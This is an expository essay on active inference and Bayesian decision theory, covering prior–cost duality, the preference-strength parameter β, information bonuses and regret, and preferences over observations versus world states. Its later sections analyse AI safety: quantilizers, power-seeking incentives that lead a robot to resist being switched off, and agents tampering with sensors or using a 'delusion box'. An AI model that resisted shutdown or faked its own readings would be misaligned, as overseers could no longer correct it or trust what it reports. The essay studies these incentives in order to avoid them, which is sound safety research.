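To evaluate an action, a Bayesian decision-maker multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability of the evidence in that state and the action's loss there. The best action has the lowest sum of these products across states. Because only the product matters, a change in the prior can cancel a change in the losses.

Leave asking and the bus aside for a moment, and compare two travellers who choose only between piers:

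| | First traveller | Second traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for north, south | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Cost of an error if the ferry is at the north, south | 4, 4 | 2.5, 10 |
| Prior times cost | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Both travellers see a queue at the north pier, which is three times as likely if the ferry leaves from there. The first now gives the north pier a probability of 0.75, so the expected loss is 1 for going north and 3 for going south. The second gives it a probability of 0.92, with expected losses of 0.77 and 2.31. Both go north, because the expected loss from going south is three times as large for each of them. They would also agree after any other evidence. An observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell whether the second traveller started out thinking the north pier more likely and missing a southern ferry worse, or thinking both piers equally likely and both mistakes equally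 bad.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, give the general rule. Multiplying the prior, the likelihood and the loss each by a different function of the state leaves the best response unchanged, as long as the product of the three functions is a positive constant. A researcher who wants to recover someone's prior therefore has to determine the likelihood and the loss separately, for instance by measuring participants' sensory noise or paying them according to a known scheme.

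In the ferry example, we can tell the two travellers apart by restoring the option of asking, provided we know that it costs each of them exactly one hour. Suppose they see evidence that is four times as likely if the ferry leaves from the south. The first traveller then gives the south a probability of 0.8, expects to lose 0.8 hours by going there, and goes. The second gives it a probability of 0.5, expects to lose 1.25 hours by going there, and asks instead. For the two to keep making the same choices, asking would have to cost the second traveller 0.625 hours when the ferry is at the north and 2.5 hours when it is at the south.

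The prior also can't replace the loss entirely, because it assigns one number to each state, whatever the traveller does. That number can reflect how much worse mistakes are when the ferry is at the south, but it can't reflect that going south is then the right choice. If all the losses were equal, all four options would be equally good regardless of the prior.

To go further, we have to give the agent priors about its own future, as Friston and colleagues did in 2012. They write that replacing costs with such priors resolves the duality between prior and cost "in one sense". It does so by adopting a convention for describing agents. Every agent has the same loss, namely surprise, so any difference between agents has to appear in their priors. We could equally well adopt the opposite convention, fixing the prior and putting every difference into the costs.

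Friston and colleagues also argue that priors are preferable because they can specify behaviour that no value function can. Walking and handwriting involve cycles. If each position of the body had a value and the body always moved towards higher values, the value would have to rise all the way round the cycle and yet end where it started. A prior over movements avoids this problem by making each next step round the cycle probable. The argument is sound if values are assigned only to positions, but rewards can also be assigned to movements, and rewarding each step round the cycle would produce the same behaviour.

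### The triviality objection

If every part of the description may vary, it is easy to make taking the bus optimal. We could set its loss to zero and every other loss to one. We could also set all the losses to zero, in which case nothing the traveller does is a mistake. We can also make it optimal to always do the opposite of what the sign indicates. No prior about the piers makes this optimal if the sign is right 80 per cent of the time and the traveller knows it, but it becomes optimal if the traveller believes the sign is right only 20 per cent of the time. This changes the traveller's model of the evidence (table A), which Wald's theorem treats as given.

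Parr, Rees and Friston (2018) use this freedom in *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* when they describe disorders as "optimal inference with suboptimal priors", meaning that a patient reasons correctly from assumptions that fit the world badly. The paper on coherence therapy suggests that clinicians ask what a person would have to believe for their behaviour to make sense. That may well be a good question to ask a patient, but finding a belief that would make the behaviour optimal is no evidence that the patient holds it, because some such belief exists for any behaviour.

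In *Testable or bust*, Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) make this objection to predictive processing, the wider family of theories that includes active inference. They argue that modellers can adjust such theories to fit any phenomenon, including ones that don't or couldn't exist. They therefore see predictive processing as a computational framework that may help people develop theories, not as a unifying theory itself.

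Defenders concede much of this. In *Computational psychiatry*, Friston grants that one could read the theorem as a licence for Bayesian "just so" stories, but he sees a practical benefit in being able to characterise any patient fully by the patient's prior beliefs. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, write that active inference is very generic and "is not meant to replace any of the existing models". They want to use it to expose the assumptions of more specific models and to compare those models on behavioural data. They also separate the general principle from the process theory, which is a falsifiable hypothesis about how neurons might carry it out. Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016), in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, describe how the comparison works. The researcher specifies a model the participant might be using, calculates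 how probable it makes each choice, and estimates the participant's preferences from the choices made. The researcher can then do the same with a rival model, such as one in which the participant learns during the task, and see which fits better.

This is a good reply for particular models. Suppose a traveller goes north on nine of ten mornings. A model that gives equal probability to every possible sequence of ten choices assigns this one 1/1024, or about 0.001. A model on which the traveller goes north with probability 0.9 each morning assigns it 0.039, about 40 times as much. If the traveller had gone north on only five mornings, the second model would have done far worse than the first. So a framework that can describe any behaviour can still contain models that data count against, just as calculus can express both true and false theories.

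But if one of these models fits behaviour best, that does not show that desires should be recast as priors. Replacing each log preference in the model with a reward, if nothing else changes, gives every choice exactly the same probability, so no amount of behavioural data can favour one version over the other. The comparison also cannot distinguish a difference in priors from a difference in losses unless the experiment has fixed one of them. This matters for Friston's patients. One person may stay at home because they overestimate the danger outside, and another may estimate it correctly but find it harder to bear. A model that allows patients to differ only in their priors will describe both as having unusual beliefs, though they might need different help.

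### From matching choices to mechanisms

In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022), Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston apply the theorem to networks of model neurons. They keep the admissibility condition and conclude that any network in the class they study is implicitly performing active inference. The theorem alone can't support this conclusion. A traveller could make the same choices as a Bayesian by following a card that lists what to do after each kind of evidence, without having any probability for the south pier. To support the claim that a network's internal states encode beliefs, Isomura and colleagues also equate the network's cost function with free energy under a particular generative model.

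The theorem also does not prove that desires are predictions. *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes the view that a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, since it expects not to be hungry later. The theorem is compatible with this view, but also with a rat that forecasts accurately and has a separate desire for food.

Experiments can help show whether people keep priors and costs separate. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) switched people between pairs of priors and costs that call for the same responses, like those of the two travellers. Someone who has learned good responses by trial and error has no reason to change, because the old responses are still the best. But someone who keeps separate estimates of how often things happen and how much errors cost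 has to revise both, and may respond differently until they have. A traveller who had noticed that the ferry now leaves from the north 80 per cent of the time, but still used the old costs, would go north too often for a while.

Sohn and Jazayeri found support for separate internal models of the prior and the cost in a task that involved judging time intervals, but not in one where people had to adjust their movements to a rotated visual display. The timing result is evidence against a complete merger of beliefs and costs, since a person who had stored only their product would have had nothing to relearn. But the costs in a timing task are very different from hunger or ambition. The rotation result isn't evidence for a merger, because people may have learned what to do without modelling priors or costs.

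Recording from the brain does not remove the difficulty. Lengyel (2025) points out that anyone who tests a Bayesian model against neural activity knows neither which probabilistic model the brain uses nor how its neurons encode the results. If the recordings don't match the predictions, the assumption about either could be wrong.

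## Setting the strength of preference: maximizing, satisficing and matching

The formula that turns a reward into a preference distribution has a free parameter, β, which sets how sharp the preferences are. Changing β can change the kind of goal the agent pursues, not only how hard it tries.

Suppose a delivery robot has to get a parcel to a customer by noon. The motorway always gets it there on time, the back road does so nine times in ten, and the road through town only half the time. The robot could have any of these aims:

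- To maximise is to get the most. A maximiser takes the motorway.
- To satisfice is to get enough. If the robot needs only an 80 per cent chance of being on time, it accepts the motorway or the back road, whichever it considers first.
- To match is to make outcomes occur with preferred frequencies. A robot that prefers to be on time nine times in ten takes the back road.

The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who argued in the 1950s that people usually look for an acceptable option and stop when they find one.

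### Why minimising risk is matching

Let the robot's preference distribution, C, give 0.9 to arriving on time and 0.1 to arriving late. The back road leads to those outcomes with exactly those probabilities, so the KL divergence between prediction and preference is zero and the back road has no risk. The motorway makes arriving on time certain, and its risk is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. A robot that picks the plan with the lowest risk therefore gives up a sure success for a gamble. A satisficer would have no reason to do this, since it doesn't mind a better chance than it needs. (Altering the clock that records the delivery could also lower the risk, but that problem concerns what C ranges over, whatever its strength.)

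The usual rule for turning scores into choices, exp(−γG), also produces matching. Suppose the robot has only two plans, one certain to be on time and one certain to be late, with scores of 0.105 and 2.303. With γ at 1, the robot chooses the on-time plan with probability 0.9 and the late plan with probability 0.1, or about one day in ten.

Whether the robot gambles also depends on whether its model places the randomness in the states or in the observations. The example assumes that traffic determines whether the robot ends up in the state "on time" or the state "late", and that the robot can tell which. A modeller could instead treat the chosen road as the state and lateness as a noisy observation of it. The back road would then have an ambiguity of 0.325, which makes its expected free energy higher than the motorway's 0.105. The robot would therefore take the motorway, even though both models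 make the same predictions about parcels.

### Raising β

Now let the reward be 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. The preferred probability of being on time is then 0.73 when β is 1, 0.90 when β is 2.2 and 0.993 when β is 5. The risks of the roads are:

| | Chance of being on time | Risk at β = 1 | Risk at β = 2.2 | Risk at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1 | 0.31 | 0.105 | 0.007 |
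| Back road | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Road through town | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 1.81 |

At a β of 1, even the road through town scores better than the motorway. The motorway scores better than the back road once β passes about 3.25. Raising β never makes certain punctuality the ideal, and at a β of 5 the robot would still prefer a road that made it late seven times in a thousand to one that never did.

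Da Costa and colleagues, in their paper on reward maximisation, prove that matching turns into maximising as β grows without limit. The proof is short. When the agent can see which state it is in, there is no ambiguity, and the score of a plan is

G = constant − β × expected reward − H

where H is the entropy of the states the plan leads to. The constant is the same for every plan, so the agent in effect maximises β times the expected reward, plus the entropy. Entropy has an upper limit, which is ln N if there are N possible sequences of states. Multiplied by a large enough β, any difference in expected reward exceeds that limit. For the robot, with two outcomes and a gap of 0.1 between the motorway and the next best road, any β above 7 is certain to be enough.

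If several plans have the highest expected reward, the agent still uses entropy to break the tie, taking the plan that leads to the most varied future states. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping its options open. That description is generous, because entropy here measures how unpredictable the future is under a plan, and having many choices is only one possible cause of that. Suppose two motorways are equally reliable, but one ends at the depot and the other leaves the robot at any of four car parks, at random. The robot takes the second, though it has no more control over where it ends up. When the agent can't observe its state directly, the tie-break also subtracts ambiguity, so it favours varied states that produce clear observations.

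We can't get the same result by setting β to infinity from the start. C would then assign zero probability to every outcome except the best, which brings back the problem of infinite risk. If the motorway closed, the robot would have no basis for preferring the back road to the road through town. The theorem avoids this because we find the best plan at each finite β, then check which plans remain best as β increases.

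### Planning one step ahead or many

The theorem is about whole plans, but an agent usually commits only to its next action. In the standard scheme, the agent gives every possible sequence of actions a weight of exp(−G), adds up the weights of the sequences that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues show that, as β grows without limit, this scheme is optimal if the agent plans only one step ahead. They could not extend the guarantee to longer plans, because the scheme ignores what the agent will find out along the way.

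Suppose all the roads are closed and the robot has to cross a river. It can take a ferry, which delivers 60 per cent of parcels on time, or go to a junction where two bridges start. One bridge is open each day, equally likely to be the left or the right, and the robot can see which when it reaches the junction. The best policy is to go to the junction, look, and cross by the open bridge, which always works. But the standard scheme scores fixed sequences of actions, and any sequence that commits to one bridge in advance succeeds only half the time, so if β is high, the robot takes the ferry.

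Adding up the weights can also mislead the agent when β is modest. Suppose action A has one good continuation, scoring 1, and action B has four mediocre continuations, each scoring 2, where lower scores are better. A gets a total weight of 0.37 and B gets 0.54, so the agent favors B, although it would do better to take A and follow it with the good continuation.

A recursive scheme called sophisticated inference corrects both faults by planning backwards. It finds the best final action for every state the agent might then be in, then the best action before that, assuming the agent will act well afterwards, and so on back to the present. The robot would go left at the left-open junction and right at the right-open one, so the scheme counts going to the junction as a sure success. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β grows without limit, the scheme becomes backward induction and is therefore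 optimal over any finite number of steps.

These proofs assume that the agent already knows the reward and how its actions change the world, and that it infers hidden states exactly. The published version of sophisticated inference infers them only approximately. The first assumption matters more for choosing β, because an agent that knows how its world works has much less to gain from exploring.

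### What information is worth

Wei showed that when an agent has something to find out, its score for a plan is proportional to the expected reward plus 1/β times the information gain. An agent with a low β will therefore give up a lot of reward for information.

Wei also asks how much reward an active inference agent loses compared with the best possible policy. This loss is its regret. The comparison includes a third agent, which has the ordinary reward and no bonus for information. Both it and the active inference agent plan as if they would never learn anything from future observations, although they do update their beliefs when observations arrive. Wei derives an upper limit on the regret of each:

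without the bonus: regret ≤ hE + Kh²dRI

with the bonus: regret ≤ hE + Kh²dRI − KhI

Here d is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and h = 1/(1 − d) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. R is the largest possible reward, and I is the average information gain per step under the best policy. E measures how far the agent misjudges the value of the best policy's actions, and K is an upper bound on how far the situations the agent reaches can differ from those the best policy leads to.

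The information bonus lowers the upper limit on regret by KhI. This improvement is modest when the agent looks far ahead, because the term it reduces grows with the square of h. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest reward of 1, the bonus removes one nineteenth of that term. Lowering this limit doesn't guarantee lower regret, since either agent's actual regret might be far below its limit.

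The result also needs some strong assumptions. One is that, on average under the best policy, new observations increase the reward the agent can earn by more than they reduce the information left to gather. Rewards must therefore be large enough relative to information, so β can't be too low. Another is that the bonus doesn't make the agent worse at judging the best policy's actions, which assumes part of what one would like to know. Wei also assumes an information gain of at least 2 at every step, because the proof replaces √(2 × information gain) with the information gain itself, which is valid only from 2 upwards. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most 0.69, so the robot at the junction could never meet this condition. Even an agent with a thousand equally likely hypotheses about a fixed fact could gain that much information at most three times. Wei calls the assumptions conservative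 and notes that in many environments the value of information soon falls to zero, which leaves little difference between the agents.

An agent with a low β may be "distracted", in Wei's word. Suppose that each hour the robot can either deliver a parcel, for a reward of 1, or watch a traffic camera on a road it never uses. The road is equally likely to be clear or jammed, so watching the camera gives an information gain of 0.69 and no reward. When β is 1, the robot delivers parcels, but when β is 0.5, the information is worth as much as a reward of 1.39 and the robot watches the camera. It keeps watching because the traffic changes every hour, whereas it would watch only once if the road's state were fixed.

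Sophisticated inference has the same problem. It already accounts for how future observations will help the agent earn reward, and then adds the information bonus. It therefore counts useful information twice and useless information once, unless β is high enough to make the bonus negligible.

### When no fixed value works

Raising β until the bonus disappears would suit an agent that knows its world, but an agent that has to learn from experience needs some reason to explore. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study agents that repeat a task over many episodes without knowing how their actions change the world. They find that the core theory doesn't specify how much weight to give information relative to reward, and that the regret of standard active inference agents can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, which means an agent keeps losing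 about as much per episode however long it practises.

The reason is that the bonus for gaining information shrinks faster than the error in the robot's estimates. After N trips along a road, the robot's estimate of how good the road is will typically be off by an amount proportional to 1/√N, while the information it would gain from another trip shrinks in proportion to 1/N. After 100 trips, the error has fallen to a tenth of its original size and the bonus to a hundredth. If trips along the best road have happened to go badly, the bonus may be too small to send the robot back, and it may abandon that road for good. In some environments, the probability of this doesn't shrink with practice, whatever fixed weight the designer gives to information.

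To fix this, Kandemir and Çelikok use the square root of the information gain, scaled by the range of possible future reward and a slowly growing factor. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step falls towards zero. With a fixed reward, though, their guarantee is no better than the one for simpler methods that count how often the agent has tried each action. Information gain has an advantage when someone chooses new goals in response to the agent's experience, because a bonus tailored to one goal may leave the agent ignorant of things that matter for the next.

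Another approach is to change the exchange rate over time. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, analyse agents that choose a series of experiments, and multiply the information gain by a "curiosity coefficient" that plays the role of 1/β. Their guarantees require at every step that

curiosity ≥ the lowest available ratio of expected cost to information gain

If the action with the lowest cost per unit of information has a cost of 2 and yields 0.5 units, the curiosity coefficient must be at least 4. Below that level, the agent may keep repeating low-cost experiments that teach it nothing. But a higher coefficient raises the limit on total regret, which includes the highest coefficient multiplied by the most information the agent could collect. It also proportionally increases the number of steps that Li and colleagues prove sufficient for learning the truth. The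 regret limit also includes any error in the agent's estimate of cost. If the estimate is off by the same amount at every step, the limit grows with every step and no longer guarantees "no-regret" behaviour.

*Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) adjusts the agent's curiosity on a schedule. The agent estimates the cost and information gain of each candidate experiment, sets its curiosity high enough for information gain to compete with cost, and lowers it as its beliefs approach a desired level of certainty. This avoids having to guess one fixed value for curiosity, but someone still has to choose the desired level of certainty.

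Sajid and colleagues write that active inference, unlike most reinforcement learning, needs no extra parameter to weigh reward against curiosity. They add that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role. This qualification largely undermines the claim, because β sets the precision of the preferences.

### Whether a soft preference is a safe one

Some researchers hope that an agent built this way will be less dangerous than one that maximises a reward. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) argues that expected free energy "promotes cautious behavior". Its example is an AI assistant that asks clarifying questions before acting on a request, to reduce its uncertainty about what the user means. Matching might also reduce the danger, because an agent with a finite β doesn't aim for the best outcome every time and so may stop short of extreme measures.

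*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the best support for this argument. It models a person who accepts choices whose average reward reaches some satisfactory level. Many probability distributions over choices have that average. The one with the greatest entropy, which assumes nothing else about the person, is proportional to exp(β × reward) for a particular β. This is the formula for C, so one could read a soft preference distribution as requiring a certain average reward and nothing more.

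The reading breaks down when an agent tries to match the distribution. A satisficer is content to exceed the threshold, but a matcher counts the excess as a fault. The distribution also gives every bad outcome some probability, because it has the greatest possible entropy. Suppose C gives 0.01 to a serious accident. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of the accident has a risk of zero, and a plan with no chance of it has a risk of 0.01. The difference is small, but a robot that always takes the lowest score, and sees plainly which outcome has occurred, would choose the plan that could cause an accident. Lowering the probability in C to one in a million makes this perverse incentive tiny but does not reverse it.

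An agent with a finite β can still pursue extremes. With β at 1, outcomes with rewards of 1 and 2 have preferred probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If the agent discovers a way to get a reward of 10, that outcome's preferred probability is 99.95 per cent. The original preference was moderate only because the available rewards were close together. A designer who tests the agent where extreme rewards are out of reach would see moderate behaviour and might wrongly expect it to continue.

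Clarifying questions are an advantage when asking is the easiest way to learn. But the information term doesn't distinguish between asking a customer where to leave a parcel and reading the customer's letters to find out. An agent that values information highly might do either, and only its preferences could rule out reading the letters.

### Thresholds and quantilizers

A designer could build a real threshold into C by giving every acceptable outcome the same probability and the rest almost none. If the customer is equally happy with delivery in any of four morning hours, each hour gets 0.25, and the robot has no reason to pursue anything better. But it does have a reason to be unpredictable, because always arriving at nine has a risk of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), while spreading its arrivals evenly over the four hours has none.

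Researchers disagree about whether satisficing is a distinct aim or whether satisficers maximize under limited resources. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) shows how the second interpretation works. A decision-maker samples some options at random and takes the best. If options are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, one sample averages 5, the best of two averages 6.7, and the best of ten averages 9.1. Each extra sample adds less, so when sampling takes time or computation, it is better to stop early. The difference between the two interpretations matters a great deal for safety, because a faster computer would lead an agent limited by its resources to search further, but not an agent that stops once it has enough.

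Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of moderation, the quantilizer, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top portion, which for a 0.1-quantilizer is the top tenth.

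A 0.1-quantilizer makes each action in the top tenth ten times as likely as in the base distribution and rules out all others. The expected harm from any side effect is therefore at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution, even if the utility function omits that side effect. If human drivers take a dangerous shortcut on one trip in a thousand, the quantilizer takes it on at most one trip in a hundred. A soft preference has no such limit, because its exponential formula keeps increasing an action's weight as the reward grows.

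MIRI also uses quantilizers to answer an old objection to satisficing, that a satisficer might build a maximiser because maximising is an effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer will rarely do so if handing over control is rare in its base distribution. But it may not be rare, since people already hand many decisions to software that optimises. Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. Repetition can also weaken the guarantee, because if a 0.1-quantilizer makes three choices separately, a particular run of three actions can become a thousand times as likely as in the base distribution.

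*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a more general reason for doubt. Its results apply to any decision rule that we can redirect by changing its goal, including satisficing and quantilizing. Suppose a robot has four possible futures, three of which require it to stay switched on. If we shuffle the rewards at random, then three times in four the best future will be one that requires staying on. A rule that settles for a good future will also tend to keep the robot on, because most of the good futures require it. This is a tendency across many possible goals, so a designer can avoid it by choosing the goal carefully.

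The same reasoning applies to C. Whatever the value of β, shuffling the rewards puts three quarters of the preferred probability, on average, on futures where the robot stays on. Matching adds a further incentive to stay on. If C assigns 0.25 to each of the four futures, switching off has a risk of 1.39, while staying on and spreading the chances evenly over the other three has a risk of only 0.29. The robot therefore has a reason to resist being switched off even though it prefers no particular future. Da Costa and colleagues describe this variety as keeping options open, but in this case a safety researcher would want to prevent it.

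*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the practical objection that a quantilizer's acceptable level of risk is "a knob to turn". Turning the knob seems to improve performance while raising the danger, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the driving example, a 0.01-quantilizer could take the dangerous shortcut on one trip in ten, and a 0.001-quantilizer could take it every time. *Embedded Agency* also asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from, and points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

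β is a knob too, and ordinary engineering gives people reasons to turn it up. A company whose robot takes the back road, or watches traffic cameras when it should be delivering parcels, will raise β because that fixes the fault. Torresan and colleagues compare softer and harder goals in a small grid world, where nothing worse can happen than failing to reach the right square. On real roads, each increase would also make the robot less willing to give up a little reward for anything its designers had left out of C.

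## Choosing between preferences over observations and preferences over the world

A delivery robot that prefers to be on time could drive faster, or it could set back the clock that records its arrival. Whether the second plan counts as success depends on what the preference distribution, C, ranges over. If C ranges over observations, the robot's goal is a certain clock reading. If C ranges over hidden states, the goal is for the parcel to arrive by noon, and the clock is only evidence of whether it did. The formula that converts rewards into preferences works for either, so the modeller has to choose.

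Most models define preferences over observations. This suits the theory, which defines surprise as the improbability of an observation, and it is also convenient. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, point out that preferred states can't be specified without a full model that includes those states, and the agent may have to learn that model first. When a neural network learns its own hidden states, each may mix several features of the world, making it hard to decide which states to prefer. Observations such as a score or a thermometer reading are available from the start. Torresan and colleagues describe a common convention in which preferences (C) cover observations when the agent sees the world only partly, and states when it sees the world fully. In the fully observed case, which includes their own grid world, states and observations coincide,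 so the choice makes no difference.

Ordinary desires seem to be about the world. Someone who wants their children to be safe would not be satisfied by a convincing illusion that they were. Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974 with an imagined experience machine that gives its user any experiences they like while their real life is neglected. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, remark that an agent built to maximise a reward signal would enter the machine, whereas one that values states of the world would not.

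### A heater and its sensor

This example and its numbers are made up for illustration. An agent looks after a room that has a heater and an accurate temperature sensor. If the agent runs the heater, the room becomes warm with probability 0.8, and the sensor reads warm with the same probability. If it tampers with the sensor instead, the sensor always reads warm, but the room is warm with probability only 0.1.

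| | Run the heater | Tamper with the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warm reading | 0.8 | 1 |
| Chance of a warm room | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Risk with a 0.9 preference for a warm reading | 0.044 | 0.105 |
| Risk with a 0.99 preference for a warm reading | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Risk with a 0.9 preference for a warm room | 0.044 | 1.76 |
| Risk with a 0.99 preference for a warm room | 0.43 | 3.82 |

An agent that assigns a prior preference of 0.9 to a warm thermometer reading runs the heater instead of tampering with the thermometer. Tampering would guarantee a warm reading, but an agent that tries to match a preferred distribution can reject a certain success. With a preference of 0.99, the agent tampers; the switch comes at about 0.924. If the preference distribution C is defined over the room's actual temperature instead of the reading, tampering scores worse than running the heater at both strengths,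 and by a wider margin at 0.99.

The form of expected free energy that includes information gain shows why the agent behaves well at 0.9. The preference for a warm reading always favours tampering, which makes that reading certain. Only the information gain favours the heater, because an accurate reading would tell the agent whether the room had warmed up, which is worth 0.50, and a stuck sensor would tell it nothing. If a warm reading has a reward of 1 and a cold one a reward of 0, tampering gains 0.2 in expected reward, so the agent tampers once 0.2β exceeds 0.50, which happens when β passes 2.5. An engineer who raised β to make the agent more reliable could therefore cause it to start tampering, and tests at a lower β would not reveal the problem.

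### Why the ambiguity term does not help

Expected free energy also penalises ambiguity, but this penalty does not discourage an agent from jamming a sensor. A stuck sensor is unambiguous because its reading is certain whatever the room is like.

In the table above, ambiguity is zero for both plans, since the working sensor is never wrong. Now suppose the working sensor is right only nine times in ten. Leaving it alone then has an ambiguity of 0.325, while jamming it still has none. The agent can also do both, running the heater and jamming the sensor. The expected free energies, with risk and ambiguity added together, are:

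| | Heat, leave the sensor alone | Heat and jam the sensor | Only jam the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 preference for a warm reading | 0.43 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 preference for a warm room | 0.37 | 0.044 | 1.76 |

An agent with preferences over readings now tampers even at 0.9, and it has no reason to run the heater as well. If its preferences are over the room instead, it heats the room but also jams the sensor to remove the ambiguity. If its preference for a warm room were weak enough, it might jam the sensor without running the heater. With a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time, jamming alone beats heating with the sensor intact when the preference for a warm room is below about 0.61.

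These plans cover only one step, and an agent that had to keep the room warm all winter would lose something by jamming its sensor. But the example shows that moving C from readings to the room does not give the agent a reason to look after its sensor. An agent that combined preferences over the room with the information gain term would have a reason, since heating would score 0.30 with the sensor intact and 0.54 with it jammed. But that combination is a different objective, equal to neither standard form of expected free energy.

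### Preferences that contradict each other

A designer might hope to play safe by specifying both kinds of preference, one for the room and one for the reading. Champion and colleagues show that these cannot be set independently if they belong to one joint distribution that uses the agent's own table A, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. The preferred probability of a reading must then be

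C(o) = Σ P(o | s) C(s)

where the sum runs over the states. Suppose the sensor is right 80 per cent of the time. If the designer prefers a warm room with certainty, the implied preference for a warm reading is 0.8. If the designer prefers a cold room with certainty, it is 0.2. Every other preference over the room gives something in between, because C(o) is a weighted average of the two. A 0.9 preference for a warm reading would require a warm room to have a probability of 1.17 and a cold room a probability of −0.17.

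In an example from Champion and colleagues, a sensor is right 60 per cent of the time and the preference for one reading is 0.8. Solving for the corresponding preferences over states gives 2 and −1, which cannot be probabilities. Rescaling cannot fix this, because table A has an inverse and the equation has only one solution. The designer can choose preferences over readings freely only if each state always produces its own distinct reading.

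This constraint does not make existing models incoherent. Champion and colleagues note that a model with preferences over readings alone, or over states alone, has no second set of preferences to contradict. The constraint matters to designers who want both, and to the theory, because active inference papers often treat the formulas as interchangeable. If the definition uses risk over observations, one can derive the form with information gain, but Champion and colleagues know of no rigorous justification for the definition itself. If it uses risk over states, the definition can be justified by assuming that the agent reaches its preferred states, but the form with information gain no longer follows. That is why the agent with preferences over the room was willing to jam its sensor.

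The two definitions agree when sensors are free of noise and reveal the state completely. Otherwise, if the preferences are compatible, the state-based value is at least as high as the observation-based one. Champion and colleagues infer that minimising the state-based value will also minimise the observation-based one. They leave open whether agents would behave differently under the two definitions, but the heater example shows that they can.

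Return to the accurate sensor, with a 0.9 preference for a warm room and no preference about whether the sensor is intact or stuck. Half the preferred probability then falls on an intact sensor, which reads warm 90 per cent of the time, and half on a stuck one, which always does. The implied preference for a warm reading is 0.95:

| | Run the heater | Tamper with the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over readings | 0.14 | 0.05 |
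| Risk over states of the room and sensor | 0.74 | 2.45 |

The second row is higher for both plans, as it should be, but the two rows rank the plans in opposite orders. So preferences over readings can lead to tampering even when they are correctly derived from harmless preferences over the world.

### The delusion box

Researchers outside active inference were studying the same problem by 2011. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) ask which of four idealised agents would use a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to replace its observations with any others.

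An agent that maximises a reward signal programs the box to report the highest reward. Suppose that the highest reward is 1, that the agent earns 0.8 on average by honest work, and that it assigns probability P to the box existing. Trying the box has an expected reward of at least P. Honest work has an expected reward of at most 0.8P + (1 − P), since it might earn the full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore try the box once P exceeds 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent, and possibly sooner.

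An agent with a goal defined by its observations uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal. An agent that tries only to predict its observations makes the box output something easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge is the exception, because the box can show it only what it has programmed the box to show, and using the box all the time would stop it from learning about the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but don't fully prove them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the last argument requires the box to be unable to generate truly random observations, since an agent that simply seeks what it can't predict might use the box to get them.

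An active inference agent with preferences over observations is part goal-seeker and part knowledge-seeker. Only the goal-seeking part favors the box, and β determines which part prevails, as it did for the heater. Random output from the box would not attract the knowledge-seeking part, because information gain measures only what an observation reveals about hidden states.

### Valuing the model instead of the reading

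Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed a remedy the same year. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), the agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. His motives depend on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen, not on anything he currently sees or hears.

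Two small simulated worlds illustrate the proposal. In one, the agent observes a switch that takes a new random value only every four steps. The agent earns a point whenever it predicts the next value correctly, and it can overwrite its own view of the switch. If it leaves that view intact, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, averaging 0.875 points per step. If it overwrites the view, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

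Hibbard generalises from this that such agents avoid delusion because they need accurate estimates to act well. This argument depends on the value of information, and he notes a gap in it. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe the world, so it has no reason to protect its sensors, though it has no reason to deceive itself either. The reason in the heater example is simpler. An agent with preferences over the room would not just tamper with its sensor, because that would leave the room cold, and this is true even if the agent never has to act again.

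Everitt and Hutter turn that simpler point into a theorem. They divide the state of the world into the condition of the agent's sensors and everything else. If utility depends only on everything else, the agent has no incentive to deceive itself. But utility could also be defined as whatever the reward sensor currently displays. This is still a function of the state, yet it gives the agent as much incentive to tamper with the sensor as a reward-seeking agent has. Preferences over states therefore remove the incentive only if they also ignore the sensor, or at least do not favour states in which it is stuck.

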